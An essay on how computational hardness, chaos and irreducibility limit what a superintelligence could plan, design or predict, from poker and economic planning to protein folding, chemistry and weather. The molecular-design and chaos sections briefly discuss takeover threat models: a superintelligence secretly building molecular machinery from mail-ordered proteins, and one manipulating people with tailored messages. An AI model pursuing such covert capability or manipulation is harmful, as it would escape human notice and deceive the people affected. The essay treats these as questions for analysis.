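Hidden information can limit even a perfect strategist. Suppose a courier must cross a river by a bridge or a tunnel, and a thief can wait at only one of them. If they choose the same crossing, the thief always succeeds at the bridge but only half the time in the tunnel. If the courier rolls a die to take the bridge one time in three, the thief succeeds a third of the time at either crossing, since half of two-thirds is also a third. A superintelligent thief who knew the courier's whole strategy but couldn't see the die would still succeed only a third of the time.

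The thief's best reply is also to choose the bridge one time in three. The two strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. For other two-player games, finding one is *PPAD-complete*. In PPAD problems, a solution must exist because a path that starts at one dead end has to finish at another, but the path may be exponentially long. Most theorists doubt that PPAD-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms.

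Sometimes a slightly different goal is much easier to compute. In a *correlated equilibrium*, the players follow advice from a trusted source, such as a traffic light, and neither gains by disobeying. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that finding such an equilibrium takes only polynomial time.

Players don't always need an exact equilibrium either. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker without any guarantee that its strategy was close to an equilibrium.

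### Breaking up a large plan

A plan of 100 steps with ten options at each step is one of 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. If a planner can set a suitable intermediate goal every ten steps, it has to search only ten groups of 10¹⁰ sequences, or 10¹¹ in total. The difficulty is choosing goals that are reachable and don't make later ones impossible.

Accepting a longer plan also helps. In the Blocksworld puzzle, a robot rearranges towers of blocks by moving one block at a time. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, but the robot can move every misplaced block to the table and then build the required towers. Each of those blocks moves at most twice, and any plan must move it at least once, so this plan has at most twice as many moves as the shortest.

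Two-player poker without betting limits has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to solve the game directly. The program Libratus instead grouped similar hands and bet sizes together and worked out a strategy for the resulting smaller game. During play, it recalculated its strategy for the later stages of each hand in more detail. In January 2017, it beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands.

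Replanning matters even more outside games, because events are hard to predict and detailed long-term plans soon go out of date. But Libratus and KataGo had exact rules and could practise on millions of simulated games. No such simulator exists for a trade dispute or a war, and opponents can make moves that nobody had listed. How well a superintelligence would do in such conflicts depends largely on how accurately it could model people, and complexity theory is little help in predicting that.

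### Planning an economy

A problem can be too large to solve even if a polynomial-time algorithm exists. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich proposed using linear programming to plan production. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi, 2012) works out how long this would take for the whole Soviet economy.

In 1983 the Soviet economy had about 12 million different products. By 2012 a desktop computer could solve a linear program with 12 million variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second. A coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan must treat each product separately in each place. With a thousand locations, there are 12 billion variables. The upper bound on the running time grows as n³·⁵, where n is the number of variables, so a thousand times as many variables take about 30 billion times as long. At that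 rate, a single plan would take about a thousand years.

A rougher plan would take almost as long to compute, because the running time depends on the permitted error only through its logarithm. Planning each part of the economy separately would save much more time, but the parts aren't independent, since they all compete for workers. Shalizi notes that if the planners ignored such links, each part would behave much like a firm, and the mismatches between the parts would resemble those of a market.

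Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years is less of a barrier than it seems. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song reduced the guaranteed running time to about n²·³⁷, which on the same assumptions would cut the thousand years to about five months, though their method isn't practical. A machine a million times faster would finish the original calculation in about nine hours. But planners may want to distinguish a million combinations of place and date instead of a thousand locations, and the original method would then take the faster machine about 30 million years.

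Fixed costs make the problem harder in a different way. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much half-empty as full, and the planners can't schedule half a flight. Linear programming can't represent such choices exactly, and problems that include them are NP-hard in general.

Shalizi's other objections aren't about computing time. Factory managers may lie about what they can produce, and somebody has to decide how many towels are worth giving up for more nappies. He accepts that planning works within firms, where profit is a clear goal, and expects faster computers to extend its reach. A superintelligence might do the calculations for a whole economy, but it would still need honest data and a way to settle what people want.

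### How well language models plan

Until recently, language models failed at even simple classical planning problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, later updated with newer models) tested language models on 360 new problems from eight domains. The models had to write complete plans without tools. The researchers also replaced all names with random strings, which doesn't affect a conventional planner but removes clues that a language model might use.

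| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Results varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches, compared with 31 for the best conventional planner, but only 16 of 45 about planetary rovers, where LAMA solved 34. Any valid plan counted as a success, but conventional planners are still much better at finding the shortest plan. They also typically finish in seconds on one processor core, while the language models need large clusters of chips.

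Language models fail more often when plans are longer. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems in which it had to dig blocks out of separate towers and stack them. The model solved some problems with more than 100 target blocks, which by a rough calculation take about 750 actions. When the researchers presented the same task as an abstract graph, it began to fail occasionally at around 90 target blocks and failed consistently above 150.

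The paper says the model's plans follow the optimum almost perfectly, but it also reports that the model found valid plans for only about 58% of the problems and plans of optimal length for 21%. When each tower held two target blocks, the share with optimal plans fell to 10%, and valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Conventional planners did worse, failing beyond about 25 target blocks, but they had only 60 seconds per problem, compared with the 30 minutes Corrêa and colleagues had given them.

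Computational hardness doesn't explain why the model fails on the simpler version. With one target block per tower, the best plan is to clear the blocks above each target and then stack the targets in order. A short program could write out that plan for thousands of blocks. The model has to produce hundreds of actions without a mistake, so a more reliable model, or one that could write and run such a program, should solve problems with many more blocks.

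Some researchers have combined language models with planning software. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that this raised GPT-5-mini's average success rate on PlanBench, an older set of mostly short planning problems, from 77% to 92%. GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of the four PlanBench categories when it used the software, and did much worse alone. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the problems with or without the software.

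## Molecules, proteins and materials

An agent can plan only as well as it can predict what its actions will do, and to make a drug, an enzyme or a better battery, it has to predict how molecules behave. Physicists have known the relevant laws for about a century. Paul Dirac wrote in 1929 that the only difficulty was that the equations were too complex to solve (quoted in O'Gorman, Irani and colleagues, 2021, *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete*). Theorists have since proved that several problems in predicting molecular behavior are NP-hard or worse. AI systems nevertheless predict the shapes of most proteins well.

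### What the hardness theorems cover

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. The *HP model* is a much simplified version of folding with two kinds of unit, 1 for those that repel water and 0 for the rest. The chain lies on a grid, and a fold scores a point for each pair of 1s that are side by side on the grid but aren't neighbours in the chain. The chain 1-0-0-1 scores nothing when it is straight and one point when it bends into a square. A chain of 100 units can fold in about 10⁴² ways on a flat grid.

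Finding the best fold is NP-complete. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved this for a three-dimensional grid, and Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues proved it for a flat one in *On the Complexity of Protein Folding*. The flat-grid proof translates the courier's problem with missing roads into a folding problem. Each address becomes a group of long strips made mostly of 1s, and the strips score well only if they lie side by side in a solid block. The 0s in each strip form a code, and the codes of two addresses match better if a road joins them. The best fold therefore puts the addresses in an order that follows the roads.

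The chains in this proof are far longer than real proteins. By the paper's formulas, a network of ten points becomes a chain of more than 10⁸¹ units, while the longest human protein has about 35,000. The proof also applies only to finding the best fold. In 1995, *Fast Protein Folding in the Hydrophobic-hydrophilic Model Within Three-eights of Optimal*, by Hart and Sorin Istrail, gave a fast method that guarantees at least three-eighths of the best score in three dimensions.

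Protein design reverses structure prediction. It starts with the shape of the chain's backbone and chooses an amino acid for each position, along with the direction in which its side chain points. The aim is to minimise the total energy of the interactions between pairs of positions. With 100 choices at each of 100 positions, there are 10²⁰⁰ combinations. Pierce and Winfree proved that finding the one with the lowest energy is NP-hard (*Protein Design is NP-hard*, 2002). Design software still solves many practical cases exactly. It discards a choice if another choice at the same position always gives a lower energy, whatever is chosen elsewhere, which can leave few enough combinations to search.

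Real proteins fold within seconds or minutes, and many fold much faster. In the 1960s Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that this is too fast for them to be trying every shape. Crescenzi and colleagues call their theorem a more compelling version of Levinthal's paradox, but there would be a paradox only if proteins solved the hard instances. *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction*, an earlier hardness paper, applies its result only to algorithms and leaves open how molecules behave.

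Some physical systems do get stuck above their lowest-energy state. In a *spin glass*, each atom acts as a tiny magnet that points up or down. Some neighbouring pairs have less energy when they match and others when they differ, and usually no arrangement suits every pair. If all the pairs have less energy when they differ, finding the lowest-energy arrangement is the Max-Cut problem. Francisco Barahona showed in *On the computational complexity of ising spin glass models* (1982) that finding a spin glass's lowest-energy arrangement takes polynomial time on a flat grid, but is NP-hard in three dimensions or when a flat grid lies in a magnetic field. A real spin glass cooled in a laboratory settles into one of many arrangements with slightly more energy than the lowest.

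Calculating the lowest energy of the electrons in a molecule can be hard even for quantum computers. O'Gorman and colleagues studied a problem that specifies the number of electrons, the electric field and a fixed list of *orbitals*, the patterns in space that an electron can occupy. The task is to decide whether the lowest possible energy is below one threshold or above a slightly higher one. They proved that this problem is QMA-complete, so quantum computers probably can't solve every case in polynomial time.

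Their proof encodes a hard problem in the choice of orbitals. It uses no atomic nuclei, so nothing would hold real electrons in those orbitals. Whether the problem stays hard for real nuclei, or for orbitals that describe a molecule well, was still an open question when they wrote. They warn against treating the result as "a categorical roadblock". They also proved that the *Hartree-Fock* method, in which each electron responds only to the average effect of the others, is NP-complete in the same setting, yet chemists have used this method routinely for decades.

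### Naam's example and AlphaFold

In early 2014 Ramez Naam wrote two guest posts for the novelist Charlie Stross, arguing that a sudden leap to superintelligence was unlikely. Gwern quotes him as saying that a dollar bought trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, when computational chemistry began, yet the field was still hard because the computation it requires grows so steeply. Naam added that some important cases of protein folding take exponential time. In *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, Hertling (2014) replied that the question depends on a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely enough.

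Six years later DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have measured but not yet published. Its median error in backbone position was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape by comparing its sequence with related sequences from other species, rather than by searching for the lowest-energy fold. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to fit, so positions that change together are probably close. AlphaFold learned to predict shapes from these patterns by training on roughly 170,000 structures, which experimenters had taken decades to measure.

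Eliezer Yudkowsky considers AlphaFold's success predictable, since evolution could hardly have found so many working proteins if folding were intractable. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* objects that evolution had billions of years and kept only the sequences that fold reliably. These fall into a few thousand families and look nothing like the chains used in proofs that folding is hard. According to the critique, training gives AlphaFold a huge amount of stored advice about this small set of proteins.

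That explains why AlphaFold doesn't contradict the theorems. But AlphaFold also predicts the shapes of many artificial proteins that have no natural relatives, and designers use it to decide which designs are worth making. The critique therefore goes too far in claiming that such a program is guaranteed to fail outside the proteins that evolution produced. If P ≠ NP, every fast program must fail on some chains in the HP model, but those needn't be chains that anyone wants to build.

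Naam was right that the computation needed for exact calculations in chemistry grows very steeply with the size of the system, but he wrongly treated this growth as a measure of how well anyone could predict the answer.

### What AlphaFold still predicts poorly

AlphaFold gives a confident position for only about 58% of the amino acids in human proteins. Much of the rest lies in *disordered* regions, which have no fixed shape. An accurate prediction for these regions would have to give the range of shapes the protein takes and how often it takes each, rather than a single structure.

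Some proteins switch between two quite different folds. In 2024, Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues tested AlphaFold on 92 of these proteins, most of which were probably in its training data. It predicted both folds for about 35% of them, and for only one of seven newer examples.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules. When Fatima Hitawala and Jeffrey Gray tested it on antibodies bound to their targets, a single run got the arrangement wrong in more than half of cases. Running it many times with different random choices improves the results. Antibodies are difficult partly because each person's immune system makes new ones, so related sequences from other species give few clues about which positions touch.

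AlphaFold is weak mostly where data are scarce. Databases usually record one shape per protein, often in a crystal or frozen, and contain much less about motion. Simulation can supply some of the missing data. In 2025 Microsoft researchers presented BioEmu, a model trained partly on simulated protein motion. It generates thousands of possible shapes an hour on one chip and predicts differences in stability to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole.

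### What accuracy costs in chemistry

An exact description of electrons has to cover every combination of their positions. Table salt has 28 electrons for each pair of atoms. On a grid with ten points in each of three directions, describing those 28 electrons would take 10⁸⁴ numbers. Chemists therefore use approximations, and the more accurate ones usually require more computation.

| Method | Growth with size n | Doubling the molecule multiplies the cost by | Gain in size from a million times more computing |
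|---|---|---|---|
| Standard density functional theory (DFT) | n³ | 8 | 100 times |
| GW, often used for semiconductors | n⁴ | 16 | 32 times |
| CCSD(T) | n⁷ | 128 | 7 times |
| Exact solution | exponential | more than any fixed factor | a few more electrons |

*Density functional theory* (DFT) replaces the full description with the average density of electrons at each point. In principle, this density determines the lowest energy exactly. But O'Gorman and colleagues note that computing the exact formula, called the universal functional, is QMA-hard in general, so chemists approximate it. *CCSD(T)* follows how electrons move in pairs and estimates the effect of triples. For ordinary molecules, its error is often below 1 kcal/mol, while DFT is often off by several. At room temperature, a 1 kcal/mol error in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted speed about fivefold, and a 3 kcal/mol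 error changes it about 150-fold.

These growth rates describe particular methods, so better methods can avoid them. Electrons that are far apart hardly affect one another, so newer versions of CCSD(T) skip most of the distant pairs. In 2013 Christoph Riplinger, Frank Neese and colleagues used one of these versions to calculate the energy of a small protein of 644 atoms.

Learned models change the trade-off further, because one group can run the slow calculations once and others can reuse the results. In 2025 Meta and its partners published Open Molecules 2025, a set of more than 100 million DFT calculations that took about six billion hours of processor time. A neural network trained on this data estimates the forces on each atom mainly from nearby atoms, so its computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms. Meta says such models can be 10,000 times faster than DFT.

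A model trained on DFT also learns DFT's errors. For crystals, the best models of 2025 reproduced DFT energies with an average error of about 0.02 electronvolts per atom. But when Scott Kirklin and colleagues compared DFT with measurements in 2015, the average difference was about 0.1 electronvolts per atom. Part of that difference came from errors in the measurements, since results from different experiments differed by about 0.08 electronvolts per atom.

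Training on better calculations can reduce such errors. Microsoft's Skala, also from 2025, is a learned approximation to the formula inside DFT, trained on about 150,000 high-accuracy energies. Its average error for the energy needed to pull small molecules apart was about 1 kcal/mol, roughly half that of one of the best conventional formulas. Over a broader range of chemistry, it was only about as good as the best conventional formulas.

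If the exact formula is QMA-hard, no fast learned model can get it right for every arrangement of electrons, unless QMA problems can also be solved quickly. It is not yet known how many useful molecules are among the hard cases. Molecules with strongly entangled electrons, such as some metal-containing enzymes, are likely candidates, and chemists hope quantum computers will help with them.

### Designs that work in the laboratory

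Protein designers often try to make a *binder*, a protein that sticks to a chosen target. In 2022, David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported binders for 12 targets. It tested at least 15,000 designs for each, and typically fewer than 1% worked. A year later, the same group's RFdiffusion, an AI model that generates new protein shapes, had a success rate of about 19% across five targets. BindCraft, which Martin Pacesa and colleagues published in 2025, averaged 46% across 12 targets, ranging from 10% to 100%.

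Success rates for designed proteins aren't strictly comparable, because the teams chose their own targets and defined success differently. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo had success rates of 9% to 88% on seven targets and 0% on an eighth. Groups at the Francis Crick Institute in London confirmed some of its results. In an open competition in 2024, the company Adaptyv Bio tested entrants' designs against EGFR, a protein involved in many cancers. About 2.5% of the designs bound to EGFR in the first round and 13% in the second.

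Even a modest success rate is useful if the designer can test several candidates. If each of 20 designs has an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 88%. But binding is only an early step towards a medicine. About nine in ten drug candidates that enter clinical trials fail, most often because they don't help patients enough or turn out to be harmful.

The evidence for new materials is weaker. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 381,000 new stable crystals. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials chemists, examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. At the same time, researchers at the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalysed the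 lab's data and concluded that it had made no new materials.

Much of the dispute was about atomic disorder. The predicted structures put each kind of atom in its own place in the crystal, but in many real compounds two metals share the same places at random. About two-thirds of the A-Lab's claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. In 2025 Microsoft reported that its MatterGen model had designed a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and that a sample's stiffness was within 20% of the target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt replied that a disordered version had been known since 1972 and was in the model's training data.

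### Can design do without experiments?

Yudkowsky described a scenario in which a superintelligence orders custom proteins by mail and uses them to build molecular machinery that works almost at once. In 2023 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal argued that computing limits make this very unlikely, and that a superintelligence would have to experiment, which would take time, lead to mistakes and give people a chance to notice.

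His main example is the *band gap*, the energy an electron needs to move freely through a material, which determines the colour of an LED. Suppose a supercomputer takes one minute to simulate 100 electrons with a simple form of DFT and 100 minutes with GW. For 10,000 electrons, DFT would take about two years and GW about 19,000 years. The simple form of DFT often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two. In results from 2006 that titotal cites, a full version of GW was still off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. A molecular machine would depend on many such properties, so errors in one prediction would carry into the next.

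Several readers answered that AlphaFold had beaten earlier methods on a problem that looked just as hard. titotal replied that this only showed that the limit for protein folding was higher than people had thought, and that other problems may be harder. An experimental physicist objected that a superintelligence wouldn't need a formula for every material, because it could work out a special approximation for the one it cared about, as a clever theorist might.

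A designer can also avoid what is hard to predict. An engineer who can't calculate how a flexible protein moves can choose a stiff one, or reuse parts that already work in living cells. The design also doesn't have to be the best possible. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak estimated that about one in 10¹¹ random proteins of 80 amino acids binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Such proteins are far too rare to find by making proteins one at a time, but common enough that a good predictor might find many.

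titotal is right that accuracy in a fixed time has a mathematical limit, but nobody knows where the limit lies for most useful problems, and the hardness theorems don't help to locate it. Those who expect almost no experiments have to show that prediction will be good enough for a whole chain of new parts. If a machine needs five new proteins and each works 46% of the time, all five work together only about 2% of the time. A designer who can test them separately needs only a few attempts at each.

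Some experiments would be necessary even with unlimited computing power. titotal points out that nobody can calculate the band gap of a particular lump of silicon without knowing its impurities, temperature and pressure. Calculations about a patient's body or a factory's raw materials would also require measurements. A superintelligence could choose its measurements well and run many at once, but cells would still take days to grow, and a drug's long-term side effects might take years to appear.

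## Predicting chaotic and irreducible systems

An agent that knows the laws of a system and has plenty of computing power may still be unable to predict what the system will do. In a *chaotic* system, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially, so the forecast eventually becomes inaccurate. In a *computationally irreducible* process, the forecaster may know the starting point exactly, but can't find the outcome much faster than by running the process step by step. Writers often treat these as the same limit, but a faster computer helps only with the second, by running the steps more quickly.

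For example, one chaotic system starts with a number between 0 and 1, and each round doubles it and drops any whole part. Multiplying the starting number by 2¹⁰⁰ and keeping the part after the decimal point gives the result of 100 rounds without working through each one. But each round doubles any error in the starting number. If that number is a measurement with an error of a millionth, the forecast is worthless after about 20 rounds, however fast the computer.

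### How far ahead precision reaches

The *Lyapunov time* of a chaotic system is the time in which a small error grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. If the Lyapunov time is 1/λ, an error of size δ grows to δ × e^(λT) after a time T. A forecast fails when this reaches the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. Solving for T gives the *horizon*:

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Measuring a system's initial state a million times more precisely extends the forecast by ln(1,000,000), or about 14, Lyapunov times. Another million-fold improvement adds only 14 more. Similarly, each time hardware gets faster by a given factor, the largest problem an exponential-time search can solve grows by a fixed amount.

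Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, applies this reasoning to a ball bouncing between three round bumpers. He wrote it for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The bumpers have a radius of 2 cm and are 5 cm apart. Because they are curved, two balls that hit at slightly different points leave at slightly different angles, and the gap between their paths widens on the way to the next bumper. Each bounce multiplies any error in the ball's predicted position by at least five. An error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, enough to turn a direct hit into a miss. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the path for more than 12 bounces.

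Heninger argues that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. But for an 80-gram ball, the principle allows a precision of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which is ten million times finer. By the same formula, the extra precision would make it possible to predict only about ten more bounces, so his broader conclusion still holds.

Chaos can also be slow. In 1989 Jacques Laskar found that the inner planets have a Lyapunov time of about five million years. At that rate, an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position would take about 115 million years to grow as large as the distance to the Sun, so this chaos does not hinder planning a space mission.

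Three bodies of similar mass can be much less predictable. Tjarda Boekholt and colleagues simulated three black holes falling towards one another from rest. In *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length* (2020), they estimated that up to 5% of such systems magnify even errors smaller than the Planck length until they change the outcome. That length is about 10⁻³⁵ metres, and known physics may not apply below it. A follow-up, *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II* (2023), calculates that an error of one Planck length must grow by a factor of 10³² to 10⁵¹ to become as large as the system, which takes only 74 to 117 Lyapunov times.

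Other starting positions of three bodies lead to regular motion. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) found regular regions within the chaotic ones even when neighbouring starting positions differed by only 1/320 of a Planck length. A tiny error inside a regular region doesn't change the outcome.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The horizon formula sets no final limit, because better measurements always add time. If weather errors doubled every two days whatever their size, measuring a million times more precisely would add about 40 days. But most meteorologists think small errors grow faster than large ones. Selz and Craig (2026) describe how this happens in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* Tiny differences between two simulations grow fastest in storm clouds, and within 6 to 12 hours the two sets of clouds no longer resemble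 each other. Waves in the air then spread the differences, and after about two weeks they have changed weather patterns across the planet.

A simple model of turbulence shows why the spread of errors from small eddies to large ones might set a fixed limit on weather forecasts. In this model, an error spreads from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large, and each step takes 63% as long as the step after it. If the last step, up to the largest weather systems, takes five days, the steps before it take about 3.2 days, 2 days, 1.3 days and so on. Measuring smaller eddies adds steps at the beginning, but these are so short that the total never reaches 14 days, however many are added.

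Forecasts don't yet reach this limit. Selz and Craig report that the rapid growth of small-scale errors would start to dominate only if measurement errors fell to about a tenth of their present size. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that such an improvement would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

### What AI weather models show about the limit

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather, and they now outperform the best physics-based models on many measures. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), Selz and Craig tested one of them, Pangu-Weather. They ran the same forecast five times, with differences in the starting conditions a thousand times smaller than today's measurement errors. In a detailed physics-based simulation, the differences grew explosively within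 hours. In Pangu-Weather they grew slowly, and after three days their energy was about 100,000 times too small.

Selz and Craig consider Pangu-Weather's behaviour a defect of the model. If the real atmosphere behaved the same way, better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. In 2026 they tested six AI models, and none reproduced the expected error growth in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast growth, but it came from numerical noise and sometimes depended on which type of processor ran the model.

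Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, argue that the atmosphere itself may be more predictable than meteorologists think. They used GraphCast, another AI model, to make forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. For each, they repeatedly adjusted the starting state to bring the forecast as close as possible to the weather that followed. This cut the ten-day forecast error by an average of 86%. In a subset of 61 forecasts, useful skill lasted 27.5 days.

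Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments relied on knowing the later weather. Vonich and Hakim claim that suitable starting states exist. They argue that if small-scale errors ruined every forecast within two weeks, no starting state should have worked for longer.

But the adjustments may have been correcting GraphCast's mistakes instead of errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they kept the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast's internal numbers for each forecast. The error over ten days fell by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state.

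Two quite different corrections fit the later weather about equally well, so a good fit doesn't show what was wrong with the original forecast. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that their new results cast doubt on their earlier interpretation, because some of the apparent skill may come from overfitting. When they accepted only changes to the starting state that improved both models' forecasts, the error fell by 31% in GraphCast and 21% in Pangu-Weather. This suggests some of the improvement is real, though the two models may share errors.

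*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes both the missing error growth and the good forecasts of AI weather models to their training data, which leave out small, fast motions. A model trained on such data learns the average effect of storms on large weather patterns without tracking the individual storms in which errors grow fastest. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that AI models that stay stable over a simulated year remove noise from their inputs.

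Pangu-Weather comes in versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that small errors in the 1-hour version grow much more like they do in physics-based models. But the 1-hour version's forecasts are useful for only 2 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. So leaving out detail can improve a forecast, although this doesn't show that real weather is predictable for a month.

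Hassanzadeh and colleagues also cite an old estimate that forecasting from past weather alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. That figure applies to forecasting by finding a past state almost identical to today's. Neural networks learn general patterns instead and need only about 40 years of records, so the estimate was a limit only on the matching method.

### Processes without a shortcut

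The usual examples of irreducibility are *cellular automata*, rows of black and white cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. This rule has a shortcut. After 1,024 steps, a cell is black if exactly one of the cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black at the start.

In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram claimed that the fastest way to learn the outcome of many processes is to run them (Grigoryan, 2026, *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*).

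The best evidence concerns Rule 110, under which a cell becomes black if it or its right neighbour is black, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all black. Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that Rule 110 is *universal*, meaning that it can carry out any computation if given a suitable starting row. Two years later, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that it can do so with only a polynomial slowdown.

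Together with the time hierarchy theorem, this rules out a shortcut as powerful as the one for Rule 90. No algorithm can compute the row at step t from every starting row in time polynomial in the length of the starting row and the number of digits in t.

Neary and Woods also proved that predicting Rule 110 for t steps, where t is comparable to the length of the starting row, is *P-complete*. A parallel machine can quickly translate any problem in P into this one. If many processors could predict Rule 110 in time that grew only like a power of log t, they could therefore solve every problem in P about that fast. Most theorists doubt that this can be done, but nobody has proved it impossible.

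These results don't show that a forecaster must run every step. A program can save some work by storing the outcomes for common blocks of cells, and many starting rows may be easy to predict. For Rule 30, one of Wolfram's main examples, even universality was unproved in 2019. That year he offered a prize for settling whether finding the nth cell of its central column takes at least about n steps. He also believes that most complex-looking processes in nature are irreducible, but this is unproven and hard even to state precisely.

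Irreducibility restricts a powerful forecaster less than chaos does. A computer that can run a million steps of Rule 110 in the time the real automaton takes for one can predict the automaton's state far in advance. Grigoryan suggests that irreducibility may leave intelligent systems with uncertainty about their own futures that no amount of computing power can resolve. A system can't simulate all of itself faster than it runs, but a faster computer could simulate it if given a copy of the system and its inputs.

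### Predicting the outline

Irreducible processes can still have predictable features. In papers published in 2004 and 2006, Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for such features in the 256 simplest cellular automata. They grouped the cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and checked whether the coarser row followed a rule of its own. They found such a rule for 240 of the automata, including Rule 110, but not for Rule 30.

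Rule 146 is an example. A cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if the only black cell among the three is the left or right one. We can divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block black only if all its cells are black. After three steps, a block is black exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were black at the start. Solid black areas therefore shrink from the edges at a steady rate, and we can calculate when they will disappear.

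The coarse rule gives almost no information about the rest of the row, where individual cells may keep changing unpredictably. Whether the rule is useful depends on what the forecaster needs to know.

In weather forecasting, the broad outline is often enough. A farmer deciding what to plant needs to know whether the coming month will be dry, not whether it will rain on a particular day. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained an AI model to predict only the slowly changing features of the weather. Its forecasts for five to six weeks ahead beat those of the leading physics-based system on several measures.

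Forecasters can also estimate probabilities. In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau ran 2,501 simulations of the solar system from slightly different starting points. In about 1% of them, Mercury's orbit became elongated enough for the planet to hit Venus or the Sun within five billion years.

The same distinction applies to people. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) reports that chaos in nerve cells typically has a Lyapunov time of less than a second. Where a brain is chaotic, even a physically near-perfect copy would soon behave differently from the original. AI Impacts infers that a superintelligence may be less able to manipulate people than some fear, because it couldn't test each message on an exact simulation of its target. But advertisers and fraudsters manage without such simulations, because they only need to know what tends to work and can try again with someone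 else.

### Steering instead of predicting

Heninger notes that professional pinball players mostly avoid the chaotic part of the table. They catch the ball with a flipper and aim for a ramp that brings it back. In a comment on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a reader replied that control usually works this way, because sensible people avoid situations where they would have to perform like a genius.

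Sometimes an agent can also make an unstable system stable. Gwern quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who paraphrased John von Neumann's ambition as "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Dyson thought von Neumann was wrong about chaos, since small pushes would only turn one chaotic motion into another. But in 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed adjustments can hold some chaotic systems in a regular state.

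Repeatedly replacing a number x with 4x(1 − x) gives chaotic results for most starting values, but 0.75 stays at 0.75. Near that point, each step roughly doubles the difference from 0.75 and reverses its sign, so 0.751 becomes about 0.748. A measurement error of 0.0001 therefore puts a forecast off by about 0.1 after ten steps.

Suppose a controller measures x before every step and adds twice the measured deviation from 0.75 to the result. If x starts at 0.751, the controller adds 0.002, and the next value is 0.749996 instead of 0.747996. If each measurement is wrong by up to 0.0001, each correction is wrong by up to 0.0002, but the next correction compensates for that error. The value therefore stays within about 0.0002 of 0.75 for as long as the controller keeps working, even though the same measurements allow a forecast of only ten steps.

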